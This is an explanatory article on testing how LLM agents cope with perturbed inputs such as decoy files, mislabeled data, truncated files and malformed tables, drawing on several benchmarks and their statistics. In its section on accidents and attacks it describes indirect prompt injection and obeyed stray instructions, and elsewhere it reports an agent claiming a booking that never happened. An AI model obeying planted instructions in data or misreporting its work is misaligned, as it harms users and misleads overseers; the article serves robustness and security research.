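# Perturbation-based robustness testing of LLM agents: what single-trial designs can and cannot show

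## What is a perturbation test of an agent, and what is a single trial?

A perturbation test of an AI agent is an experiment in which researchers give the agent a task, change something in the task's surroundings that a competent agent should handle, and compare the results. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file reader or a program that runs code, and reading what they return. The change might be an out-of-date file, a mislabeled column or a tool that times out. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads an outdated policy document and approves a refund that the current rules forbid. The same agent might do well on a benchmark where every document is current.

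Many published tests run each combination of task, condition, model and surrounding software only once. What these tests can show depends on how much agents vary between attempts and on which question the researchers are asking.

### The agent loop

Suppose a folder holds twelve spreadsheets of March expenses, one per employee. The agent must add up the expenses and write a short report with the total, which is 8,412 dollars.

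The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or, in many papers, the scaffold, sends it the instruction and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to list the files, the harness carries it out, and the list of twelve names is added to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to open a spreadsheet, and the loop continues until it has written the report and stops. The harness also determines what to drop when the accumulated text grows too long and how to handle a failed tool call. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. A separate program, the evaluation harness, starts the attempts, records them and collects the grades. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two kinds of harness and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating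 a model and its harness together.

The oracle is the check that determines whether a task counts as a success. For the expense folder, it could be a script that checks that the report contains 8,412 and that the agent has not altered the records. The oracle should check the result rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Some oracles give partial credit. In one sales-data task from Yao and colleagues, a run that passes three parts and fails the reporting part, weighted 0.21, scores 0.79. When many answers are acceptable, researchers often use another language model as the grader. Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) do this for bioinformatics work in *BioAgent Bench*, and they warn that such a grader can be inconsistent from run to run.

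### The perturbed copy

The folder as described is the clean condition. To make a perturbed copy, a researcher adds a thirteenth spreadsheet, an old draft that repeats receipts worth 725 dollars already present in the employees' files. The agent still has everything it needs, and the right answer is still 8,412. An agent that adds up every file in the folder reports 9,137 and fails. The noise generator in *DuMateBench* (2026) similarly adds stale outputs, duplicate records and irrelevant documents, and leaves the necessary inputs unchanged.

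The comparison is informative only if the two copies are otherwise identical. Xu and colleagues have an independent language model verify that exactly one thing has changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to success remains and the task still runs. If nothing in the folder distinguished the old draft from a genuine thirteenth employee's file, a failure would be evidence that the task was unfair.

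The method comes from two software engineering practices, metamorphic testing and fault injection. Metamorphic testing, proposed in a 1998 report whose online edition is *Metamorphic Testing (2020)*, builds new test cases from ones a program has already passed. Fault injection deliberately breaks parts of a system to see whether the rest still works. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies both to agents and treats two versions of a task as equivalent when they should lead to the same end state, whatever steps the agent takes.

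### What "robust" means

An agent is robust to the old draft if it succeeds about as often with the draft as without it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide accuracy under perturbation by clean accuracy and cap the ratio at 1. Xu and colleagues report the percentage of accuracy lost. An agent that passes 80% of clean tasks and 60% of perturbed ones has a ratio of 0.75 and a loss of 25%. Because of the cap, an agent unaffected by the perturbation has a ratio a little under 1 on average, since chance differences between its two scores can lower the ratio below 1 but can't raise it above 1.

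Damaged inputs need a different standard. Suppose a failed download has cut one employee's spreadsheet off halfway. Nobody can recover the true total from the folder, so an agent that reports a confident figure has failed, however neat the report. The agent should name the broken file and stop, or ask for a new copy. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or hands the matter to a person. An agent can therefore show robustness either by still completing the task or by correctly reporting that the input is damaged.

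Some outcomes fall between these two. Fa and colleagues wanted their agent to detect corrupted data and avoid proceeding with it, but in several tasks it flagged the corruption and carried on. For the expense folder, a manager would probably accept a partial total with a plain warning about the broken file, but would not accept a bare total with the warning only in the agent's working notes. The test designer has to settle such cases beforehand and adapt the oracle, because a script that checks only for 8,412 would fail an agent that gave the partial total and the warning. Xu and colleagues make this adjustment when they remove information, requiring the agent to ask for the missing item before a simulated user supplies it. The clean condition exposes agents that report damage at every oddity, because they will also refuse to total an intact folder.

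Robustness differs from consistency, which is how similar the results of identical attempts are. An agent that passes half its attempts on the clean folder and half on the perturbed one is perfectly robust to the perturbation, but its consistency is about as low as possible.

### Accidents and attacks

The old draft is in the folder because somebody forgot to delete it. A stranger could also put a file there on purpose, with a line telling the agent to email the records to an outside address. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, in order to divert it into harmful actions. Perturbation tests of the kind described above cover accidents like the forgotten draft.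 Rabanser and colleagues likewise include natural variation and incidental faults but exclude attacks. Pan and colleagues, however, list adversarial conditions among the circumstances that a reliability claim should specify.

The two kinds of test call for different statistics. In the competition that NIST describes, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. One success matters a great deal in security because attackers can find what works and reuse it. Forgotten drafts don't adapt to the agent, so the useful statistic for them is the agent's average failure rate across the sort of clutter that real folders contain.

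Some accidental perturbations look like attacks. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) embeds three stray instruction-like fragments in each text, drawn from a pool of more than 40 modeled on those found in ordinary documents, such as hints about output format or preferred language. The expense folder might contain a receipt with the note "convert all amounts to euros", which someone once wrote for a bookkeeper. An agent that obeys the note has mistaken data for a command, exactly as a hijacked agent does, but the perturbation counts as accidental because nobody was trying to mislead the agent.

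### One run as one toss of a coin

A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by one agent at one task from a fresh starting state. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), every run begins in the same workspace and is independent of earlier runs, so two runs of the same configuration differ only in what the agent does. If the report from an earlier run were still in the expense folder, the agent would be attempting a different task in the next run.

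Runs of the same task can end differently even when they start identically. The model usually generates its words partly at random, and an early choice, such as which file to open first, changes what the agent reads afterwards. Each task therefore has a success probability p, which is the share of runs the agent would pass if researchers could repeat the task without limit under fixed conditions. A single run is like one toss of a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p.

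The variance of a toss follows in two steps. Let X be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that the average of X is p. Because X² equals X for both values, the average of X² is also p, and the variance (the average of the square minus the square of the average) is

p − p² = p(1 − p).

If an agent passes a trial with probability p, the variance of its pass/fail result is p(1 − p). This is zero for an agent that always passes or always fails, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and at most 0.25, at p = 0.5. With partial credit, the pass/fail model is only an approximation, but the variance of a score between 0 and 1 with average p still cannot exceed p(1 − p).

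A single trial reveals very little about p, the agent's probability of passing. An agent with p = 0.3 still passes three times in ten, and a single pass rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of p below 0.05. The perturbed folder has its own value of p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the old draft appears, the perturbation reduces this agent's probability of passing this task by 0.3, but one clean run and one perturbed run each produce only a pass or a fail.

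In a single-trial design, researchers run each combination of task, condition, model and harness once. Each cell in a results table usually averages results over many tasks for one model and harness, with or without a perturbation, which tends to hide the chance variation in individual results. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a cell can cover hundreds of tasks and still be a single run. In one of Jarmak's own comparisons, over only five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054, with an advantage of 0.300 on one task. After three runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the advantage on that task was zero. Over several hundred tasks, lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel, so the average can be informative even though no individual result is.

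### Three things called variance

People who write about agent tests use "variance" for at least three different spreads.

Tasks differ in difficulty. An agent may total twelve tidy spreadsheets nearly every time and rarely manage forty scanned receipts in three currencies; Anthropic gives the illustration of a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another. Repeated runs of the same task differ too, by the p(1 − p) of the coin. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the names data variance for the spread between tasks and prediction variance for the spread between runs, and adds them to get the total. For pass-or-fail scores, with p̄ as the average success probability over all tasks, the sum is

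p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of p between tasks) + (average of p(1 − p) over tasks).

A single-trial design shows only the left-hand side, the total variance. Suppose one agent always passes the same fifty of a hundred tasks and always fails the other fifty, while a second agent has p = 0.5 on every task. The total variance is 0.25 for both, but it comes entirely from differences between tasks for the first agent and entirely from run noise for the second. If each agent runs through the hundred tasks once, both pass about fifty, and the results can't distinguish them. The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, the average of (2p − 1)², would be 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second, but estimating it requires repeated runs.

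The remaining spread is between models or harnesses. Yao and colleagues take each model's average score in seven harnesses and report the standard deviation of those averages. For GPT-5.6 Sol on general tasks, it is 1.93 points on a 100-point scale. This describes how much the choice of harness affects a model's score. It doesn't measure whether the agent gives the same result twice, although it includes some run noise because each average rests on one run per task. "Low variance" might therefore mean that an agent does equally well on easy and hard tasks, that it gives the same result twice, or that its model works equally well in any harness.

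### Why researchers run each cell once

Researchers usually run a single trial because of cost. Yao and colleagues tested 274 general tasks with seven harnesses and ten models, and 26 tasks involving images and other media with seven harnesses and seven models. They ran each of the 20,454 combinations once "because of evaluation cost". A run cost about $0.25 on average, excluding two models that they hosted themselves. At that price, the 16,254 runs on paid models come to roughly $4,000, and ten repetitions would come to roughly $40,000, plus the cost of hardware for the two self-hosted models.

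Perturbations multiply the number of runs again. With twelve families of change, as in *AgentPerturb*, every clean run requires twelve perturbed runs. Long tasks make repetition even harder. Fa and colleagues allow workflows of up to four hours, and even in the part of their study devoted to repetition, they ran one task only once because it needed so many resources. They also ran each task once under each perturbation, and say that readers should treat those results as "suggestive".

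Some studies run each trial more than once. The acoustics study ran each combination of configuration and prompt ten times. *When Agents Fail* (2026) used four repetitions, which brought its main comparison of three models and four harnesses to 35,472 scheduled attempts. But running a task three times costs about three times as much as running it once, and the same money could often pay for three times as many tasks. A researcher who wants to know how much clutter hurts an agent on average, across the kinds of work people give it, may well do better with the extra tasks. Extra tasks can't replace repeats for finding out whether the old draft makes this agent fail on this folder.

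## How are distractor files, misleading metadata, truncated inputs and format violations built?

The old draft in the expense folder is a distractor because it adds irrelevant material without changing the twelve spreadsheets the agent needs. Researchers can also give files misleading names, dates or version labels, cut off part of a file, or break the format a program needs to read it. The table shows one edit of each kind. The instruction never changes, and a competent agent either reports the total of 8,412 dollars or accurately explains why it can't.

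| Family | Edit to the expense folder | What must stay fixed | Correct response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Add an old draft that repeats 725 dollars of receipts | The twelve spreadsheets, and some sign that the draft is a draft | Leave the draft out and report 8,412 | Add up every file and report 9,137 |
| Misleading metadata | Rename one employee's March spreadsheet "February" | The dates and amounts inside the file | Check the dates inside and include the file | Skip the file because of its name |
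| Truncation | Cut one spreadsheet off halfway | The other eleven files, and some sign of the loss | Report the file as incomplete, or restore it from another copy | Report a lower total with no warning |
| Format violation | Delete the row of column names from one spreadsheet | Every receipt and amount | Read the rows correctly, or report that the file is unreadable | Lose the first receipt, which the program takes for column names |

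### Distractors

A distractor can be a whole file, a column or a few rows. In their bioinformatics tests, Fa and colleagues added whole files, then searched the agent's commands for each decoy's name to see whether its data had entered the analysis. Decoy data entered the analysis in two of ten tasks. In one, the agent collected every file whose name ended in ".genomic.fna", including the genome of the wrong organism. In the other, the agent used a viral database when the task needed a bacterial one.

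Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, placed distractors inside the tables. They took questions about spreadsheets and CSV files (plain-text tables, usually with commas between the columns), edited the data by 19 rules, and ran eight models that could execute code. Three of the rules add distractors: a column whose name resembles the needed one, a set of related but useless columns, or rows marked as not being real records. The marked rows caused the most failures in all eight models, even though the marks make them the easiest distractors to rule out. An agent that adds up a column with one line of code may never look at the marks.

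Shi and colleagues count only questions that a model answered correctly before the edit. Across all twelve rules that preserve the answer, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed 9.1% of the edited versions, and the worst, Qwen3-30B-A3B, failed 37.0%. Some of these failures would occur without any edit. An agent that passes a question with probability 0.9, whether or not the table has changed, will fail 10% of the edited versions even after passing the clean one. Comparisons between rules are more reliable, because random variation between runs affects all of them. Shuffling the rows or columns had little effect, so the much larger effect of the marked rows is probably real.

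An agent could score perfectly on distractors by ignoring everything the user hadn't mentioned, but it would then miss notes it needs in real folders. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs a necessary cue with a distractor. Its Task Alignment Benchmark adapts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents do technical work by typing commands. For each task, the researchers moved a needed detail from the instruction to a file or command output that agents usually read, and added an unrelated request next to it. In the expense folder, the exchange rate for one employee's receipts might move from the instruction to a note whose next line asks for a list of the computer's installed programs.

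These distractors are stray instructions rather than decoy files. Following them does not spoil the main task, so the ordinary oracle would not detect that an agent had done so. Each distractor therefore calls for an action that leaves a trace, such as a new file, which a second check can detect.

Mavali and colleagues ran ten models three times per task in one harness and computed two rates. Cue utilization, U, is the share of runs that solve the task, counting only runs in which the cue reached the agent and tasks that the agent could already solve with the full instruction. Distraction resistance, R, is the share of runs that leave the distractor alone, counting only runs in which the distractor reached the agent. The overall score is

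T = U × R.

GPT-5.5 had a U of 85% and an R of 27%, which gives a T of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a U of 77%, an R of 94% and a T of 72%. On the original Terminal-Bench tasks, the two scored almost the same, at 73% and 70%. The 67-point difference in R is much larger than the standard deviation between repetitions, which was one or two points for these models. U and R come from different sets of runs, so T is not the share of runs in which an agent did both things right.

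The cues also exposed a fault in some defenses against prompt injection. One filter cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini carried out distractors from 65% to 3%, but the model's task success fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the cues. A test with only distractors would have missed this failure and made the filter look highly effective.

### Misleading names, dates and version labels

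A file with a misleading name must contain evidence that the name is wrong. If every row of a spreadsheet named "February" has a March date, an agent that opens the file can see the error. If the rows have no dates, the name is the only evidence, and an agent looking for March data could reasonably skip the file. Likewise, an old draft named "final" is a fair test only if other evidence, such as a revision date inside the file, shows which copy is current.

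The evidence on this family is the thinnest of the four. Fa and colleagues scrambled the metadata in one task, which was to identify the genetic variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis. The agent carried on even though the metadata contradicted the instruction, and its results were wrong. They ran this test only once, and they list misleading names and metadata among the things their suite covers poorly.

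*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to tools instead of files. One perturbation gives the correct tool a misleading description and adds a wrong tool whose name ends in "_Fast" or "_Budget". A companion version gives the wrong tool a neutral ending, "_1". Comparing the two versions separates the effect of an attractive name from the effect of having two similar tools. A test of file names could copy this design by calling the old draft "March_final" in one variant and "March_1" in another. But the benchmark's 199 seed tasks are single-turn tool calls, so they can't show whether an agent would notice that a file's name is false after opening it.

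Labels inside a table can mislead too. One of Shi and colleagues' rules gives two different columns the same name. For example, "Amount" might head both the sum an employee claimed and the sum the company approved. The models they tested almost never flagged the duplicate name. Because this edit removes the only means of telling the columns apart, it tests whether an agent notices an ambiguity, not whether it checks a label against the contents. None of these studies gives a failure rate for files with correct contents but the wrong name.

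### Truncated inputs

A spreadsheet cut off between two rows can look like a complete but shorter file, so a fair test has to leave some sign of the cut, such as a missing final row or a cover sheet that lists 40 receipts when the file has only 19. The researcher also has to decide whether to leave a complete copy in the folder. If there is one, the agent can recover the missing rows and report the full total of 8,412; otherwise, it can only ask for the complete file or report that the total is incomplete.

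Truncation can also happen after the agent opens an intact file, because many harnesses shorten long tool results before passing them to the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) measured this in a working system over 720 runs. The harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. It kept the first 6,000 characters of each and dropped the rest, so whether the model received a piece of information depended on its position. In 742 calls with shortened results, one field reached the model 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%. The complete file remains on disk, and an agent that notices the truncation can read the rest.

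An agent's response to truncated tool output may depend on how the harness announces the cut. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 recorded runs of coding agents, in which 518 tool results carried a truncation notice. When the notice included advice on narrowing the search, the agent narrowed it in its next action 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a notice without advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and the two kinds were not assigned at random, so the commands that triggered them may also have differed. Still, researchers who truncate tool output should treat the notice's wording as part of the perturbation and keep it constant.

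*Harness or Model?* (2026) tested truncation by comparing a 100,000-byte limit on tool output with a 30,000-byte limit, on 12 coding tasks with one run each. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so the researchers could not establish whether any result had been long enough to reach the lower limit. They withdrew their earlier conclusion and now call the test inconclusive. A truncation experiment has to record the original length of each result and every cut made.

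Incomplete data is common enough in practice to justify such tests. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection, found 38 instances of missing data or fields, more than of any other problem. But the published tests mostly delete whole values, columns or files, or shorten tool results. Fa and colleagues name partial truncation as another gap in their suite, and there is still little evidence about files that stop halfway.

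### Format violations

A program can read a malformed file without any error and still get it wrong. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly geomagnetic measurements that have no column names. The usual command for loading a table uses the first row of data as the column names. When the program merges the files, it produces a table 260 times too long, again without an error. *Fat-Cat* (2026) describes a case closer to the expense folder. An agent had to add up sales by city from a spreadsheet with misspellings such as "Wharvton" for "Wharton". It selected only the rows with the correct spelling, and its total was 30% too low.

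Both are single cases that the researchers chose to illustrate their own systems, so they show how the failure happens but not how often. *ChartDesign* (2026) reports one of the few averages. Removing column names and adding blank lines to CSV files lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for a model trained to choose chart designs, and by about 18 for one without that training. Choosing a chart is a much shorter task than an agent's work on a folder.

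There is far more evidence about valid files in an unexpected format. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the same records as plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (text with labeled fields) and CSV. They took 250 records from each of four datasets on medicine, lending and social decisions, and submitted them through the file-upload services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. With three repetitions, they made 48,000 runs in total.

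For 41.33% of records, at least two formats led to different decisions. That figure mixes the effect of the format with random variation between runs. If a service independently makes the right yes-or-no decision with probability 0.9 in each of the four formats, all four decisions agree with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.656. At least two would then differ in 34% of cases, even though the format has no effect.

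The average accuracies are better evidence. On a dataset of patient records, accuracy across the four services averaged 93.05% for plain text and 67.92% for CSV. The largest drop for a single service is given as 56 points in the body of the paper and 53.63 in the abstract. Converting the CSV files to Markdown raised the OpenAI service's accuracy from 69.93% to 98.67%, so the CSV files still contained the information needed to answer.

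CSV also made some services less consistent. On the same patient records, the OpenAI service gave identical decisions in all three repetitions for only 14% of records in CSV, compared with more than 95% in each of the other formats. A single run per format could not have shown this inconsistency. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o from August 2024, so current services may do much better. Every file was valid, so the study measures the effect of changing the format but not how agents handle a file that violates its format.

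### When the oracle must change

The oracle depends on whether the edited folder still supports exactly one answer. Twelve of the rules in Shi and colleagues' benchmark keep the question answerable, and the model must give the original answer. The other seven remove necessary evidence or make it contradictory, and the model must identify what is wrong and either decline or ask for clarification. In those cases, a concrete figure counts as a failure even if it matches the original answer.

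The oracle depends on the rest of the task as well as the type of edit. For a truncated spreadsheet, it depends on whether there is a backup copy. Deleting the column names is harmless if one column plainly contains dates and the other amounts, but it makes the task unanswerable if both columns contain amounts and only one is relevant.

For the unanswerable questions, Shi and colleagues use another language model as the judge. A response earns 1 point for declining with the right reason, 0.5 for mentioning the problem but giving a substitute answer, and 0 for answering without mentioning the problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.21%. Claude Sonnet 5, the most robust on answerable questions, averaged 13.58%. Across all models, the average was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it was contradictory, for example when two records gave different values for the same fact.

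These scores depend on the test designer's idea of a good response. For example, a partial expense total with a plain warning would get only half credit. Shi and colleagues found that scores rise considerably, but remain low, when the prompt mentions possible damage. So the test partly measures whether a model treats declining as an option when nobody has mentioned it.

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) edited the text or tables that agents had extracted from files, not the files themselves. They made edits such as swapping columns, changing numbers, deleting passages and adding irrelevant columns. The agents were a team of specialists that passed extracted information to one another, and they worked on 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Using three models, the researchers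 made 614 comparisons between a clean and a perturbed run. They compared the perturbed run's answer with the clean run's even when the edit had removed evidence.

In 40.3% of comparisons, the agents took different steps but reached the same answer as in the clean run. In 39.9%, both the steps and the answer changed, and in 15.3% the answer changed while the steps stayed nearly the same. Neither changed in the remaining 4.5%. In one spreadsheet task, stray symbols in the numeric cells made the agents take nine steps instead of three, but they still reached the same answer. An oracle that checks only the answer would miss the extra steps.

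The answer changed in 55.2% of comparisons, but this isn't a failure rate. Deleting a critical sentence can make the original answer impossible to recover, and an agent that correctly reported the gap would be counted as having changed its answer. The measure also counts a repeated wrong answer as recovery. Mazhar and colleagues checked for random variation between runs by repeating clean runs five times on 20 tasks, and the sequence of steps barely varied. They don't report how much the answers varied, so the share that would have changed without any edit is unknown.

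### What makes a perturbed task fair

A fair test must meet the conditions that Xu and colleagues check in *AgentPerturb*, mainly that the goal stays the same, the task can still be completed, and only one thing changes. Researchers must also state how severe the change is, and the edit must not look planted.

The hardest of these requirements to verify is that an agent can still solve the task. Mavali and colleagues ran each task's known solution in an edited environment that contained the cue, to confirm that it still worked. They also ran it together with the action the distractor requested, to confirm that obeying the distractor would not break the task. But a known solution can work even when no agent could discover it, so four computer scientists reviewed every task. Of the 89 tasks, 60 needed revision, most often because the cue did not fully restore what the researchers had removed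 from the instruction. The researchers also excluded six tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 could solve without the cue.

Shi and colleagues check each edit by having a language model answer the edited question without knowing what the edit was. The model must give the original answer if the edit was meant to be harmless, or find no supported answer if it was meant to be destructive. Human experts then review the remaining candidates, and a candidate stays only if at least 90% of their votes call it valid. About 86% of the reviewed candidates passed. Without this review, the expected outcome would have been doubtful for roughly one edited task in seven, which is more than the 9.1% failure rate of the most robust model.

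Making only one change at a time takes care. Adding an old draft and naming it "final" introduces both an extra file and a false label. If the agent uses the draft, the researcher can't tell which was responsible without also testing a variant in which the draft has an accurate name. The smallest edit doesn't always make the best test, either. When Zhang and colleagues converted records to CSV, they put each field in its own cell, as a person would. Putting a whole record in one cell would have kept the text closer to the original, but it would have tested a kind of file that hardly anyone makes.

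The edit must also not look artificial, because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently. A file named "distractor.xlsx" is an obvious giveaway. A draft created on the day of the experiment is a subtler one if everything else in the folder dates from March. The draft still needs an honest sign that it is a draft, of a kind found in real folders, such as an earlier revision date. Mavali and colleagues rewrote their cues and distractors to suit the surrounding file, but they also put a unique code such as "TAB-8f3a" in each one to track it, which an agent might find odd.

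The codes also established whether the edit reached the agent, which many tests neglect to check. The file or output with the cue and distractor appeared in only 78% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. An agent that never opens the relevant file has not resisted the distractor, so a study that counts such runs as successes will make an agent that reads little look robust.

### Stating and matching severity

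A finding that distractors do more harm than truncation means little if the distractors were severe and the truncation was slight. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) scores each perturbation by how much information it degrades, and derives light and heavy versions from the same clean task. The heavy versions score higher by design, but accuracy does not necessarily fall as the score rises. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their harmless edits, which they sort into four levels of difficulty. The highest level caused 2.82 times as many failures as the lowest, but the third level caused slightly fewer than the second.

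Severity also depends on context, in ways the size of the edit would not predict. In Mavali and colleagues' benchmark, the model MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, but only 50% of those tailored to it. Placing a useful cue next to a distractor made two models 9 to 19 points more likely to carry out the distractor.

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tried to compare two classes of edit at equal severity. One class rewords a question through paraphrase or synonyms. The other changes its presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence. None of these edits should change the correct answer. Zhang and Guo tested ten models on two mathematics benchmarks and one general-question benchmark, in two harnesses. With some additional configurations, this gave 68 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, or cells, each with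 20 to 50 original questions.

For each class, they calculated how often the agent's answer differed from its own answer to the original question, and then subtracted:

Δ = (rate of changed answers after rewording) − (rate of changed answers after a presentation change).

To match severity, they measured each edit by its edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. Paraphrases averaged 0.480 and layout changes 0.078, so a raw comparison would mix the effect of an edit's type with the effect of its size. Within each cell, they sorted the edits into ten bins by distance and kept equal numbers of both classes from every bin. If a bin held eight paraphrases and five layout changes, they would keep five of each. They then recalculated Δ from the remaining edits.

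The average gap was 18.90 percentage points before matching and 19.69 after, and it was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. Three other measures of severity, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and length, gave gaps of between 19.04 and 20.91 points. So the gap doesn't come from the rewordings being larger edits, at least by these measures.

The agents ran once on each version, so no single changed answer shows that the edit, rather than run noise, caused the change. But noise changes some answers in both classes, and if neither kind of edit had any effect, the expected gap would be zero. Noise therefore can't easily explain an average gap of almost 20 points.

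The quality of the rewordings is a bigger worry. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote them, and a somewhat larger Qwen model checked that they preserved the question, whereas fixed rules produced the presentation changes. If some rewordings accidentally altered the question, agents were right to change their answers. The gap was 11.10 points in the 48 cells without Qwen models, which implies about 40 points in the 20 cells with them. A model from another family re-examined 1,486 of the Qwen judge's decisions and agreed with it only moderately. On that sample, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 cells. Zhang and Guo also tested a new model in four cells where they had predicted a positive gap, and found an average gap of 1.08 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

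Edit distance would be a poor measure of perturbation size for the expense folder. Changing "March" to "February" in a file name alters a few characters but can remove an employee from the total, while a long, obviously irrelevant file adds thousands of characters and may have no effect. A more useful measure is how much the expected mistake would change the answer. Counting the old draft would add 725 dollars, or 8.6% of the correct total. A researcher could match it with a truncation that removes 725 dollars of receipts, so that a careless agent reports 9,137 dollars with the draft and 7,687 with the truncation. Even then, the truncation may make the task unanswerable, which the draft does not, so a difference in scores would partly reflect how readily the agent reports a problem.

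## What do suites that perturb instructions, tools and context find?

Besides files, an agent relies on the user's request, written procedures, earlier conversation, tool descriptions and tool outputs. Four test suites change these inputs, and their results appear to conflict. Xu and colleagues found that their edits lowered agents' average score by more than a fifth, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, found similar drops. Gupta found a smaller drop from rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats almost perfectly, but that some did worse when a request was reworded.

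The suites also differ in size and in how often they repeat each run.

| Suite | Tasks | Models | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 25 office tasks and 25 tool-use tasks | 10 | Codex CLI | 1 per clean task and 1 per variant, with 12 variants per task |
| Gupta | 20 short tasks in four domains | 2 | ReAct and Reflexion | 2 per combination |
| Wang and colleagues | A quarter of the tasks in two service benchmarks, and 500 search questions | 24 | Not compared | 4 per task |
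| Rabanser and colleagues | 26 airline tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks | 15 | One per benchmark | 5 per clean task, and 5 paraphrases of each task |

### Twelve ways to corrupt an agent's inputs

Xu and colleagues perturb four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the conversation carried over from earlier, and the tool contract, which consists of the tools' names, arguments and descriptions. They corrupt each target in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error. This gives 4 × 3 = 12 perturbation families. For the expense folder, the twelve might look like this:

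| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Leave out which month to total | Add an old request about travel bookings | Misspell an employee's name |
| Written procedure | Leave out the rule for converting foreign currency | Keep an obsolete approval procedure beside the current one | Put the approval step before the checking step |
| Earlier conversation | Drop the message that explained where the folder is | Add a chat about another department's budget | Attribute a receipt to the wrong employee |
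| Tool contract | Hide an argument that the file reader requires | List the file reader twice under similar names | Call the tool "read-file" when its real name is "read_file" |

The researchers build each variant in four steps. First, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the clean task and picks a target and a type of corruption that suit the task. A model then writes the edit, guided by examples and a list of permitted changes. It must not alter any figure or date the answer depends on, or use words such as "trap" that would reveal the test. Next, the researchers adapt the grading for variants where the agent has to ask for missing information. Finally, another model checks that the variant is fair. Any variant that fails goes back for a new edit.

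One of their cases shows the result. The agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer, using the formula

(X − Y) × Z,

where X is the buyer's own market value as a multiple of its earnings, Y is the multiple it pays for the target company, and Z is the target's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = 466 million dollars, the answer is 5,871.6 million. The edit deletes X from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation. X still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open, and the simulated user will supply it on request. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, asked nothing, and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million. That is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds.

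The "incorrect" edits are often milder than the name suggests. The editing instructions call for typos, wrong capitalization and near-miss names that a careful agent can still interpret. For the conversation edits, the office tasks come with no earlier conversation, so a model invents one, corrupts it and places it above the request. One clean run per task serves as the baseline for all twelve families. Unless that run includes an intact version of the invented conversation, the comparison mixes the effects of the corruption and the extra text.

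### Where the losses fall

Xu and colleagues took their tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long workflows across many software applications. Each of the ten models made 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs on each benchmark, for a total of 6,500 runs. The appendix specifies "a single trajectory per episode", so this is a single-trial design. The harness retried requests that timed out or hit a rate limit, but the researchers did not repeat completed runs.

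Their main measure is the relative loss, which for a clean score C and a perturbed score P is

L = 100 × (C − P) / C.

Every model lost accuracy on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Averaging the ten models' individual relative losses gives 21.6% and 29.9%. The Toolathlon figure is higher under this method because models with few successes count as much as models with many. In points, the drop was larger on APEX-Agents (15.3) than on Toolathlon (6.6).

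The researchers kept only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which the clean run and all twelve perturbed runs finished within their computing budget. If a perturbation sometimes sends an agent into a long loop, tasks where this happened were less likely to be kept, so the reported loss may be too low.

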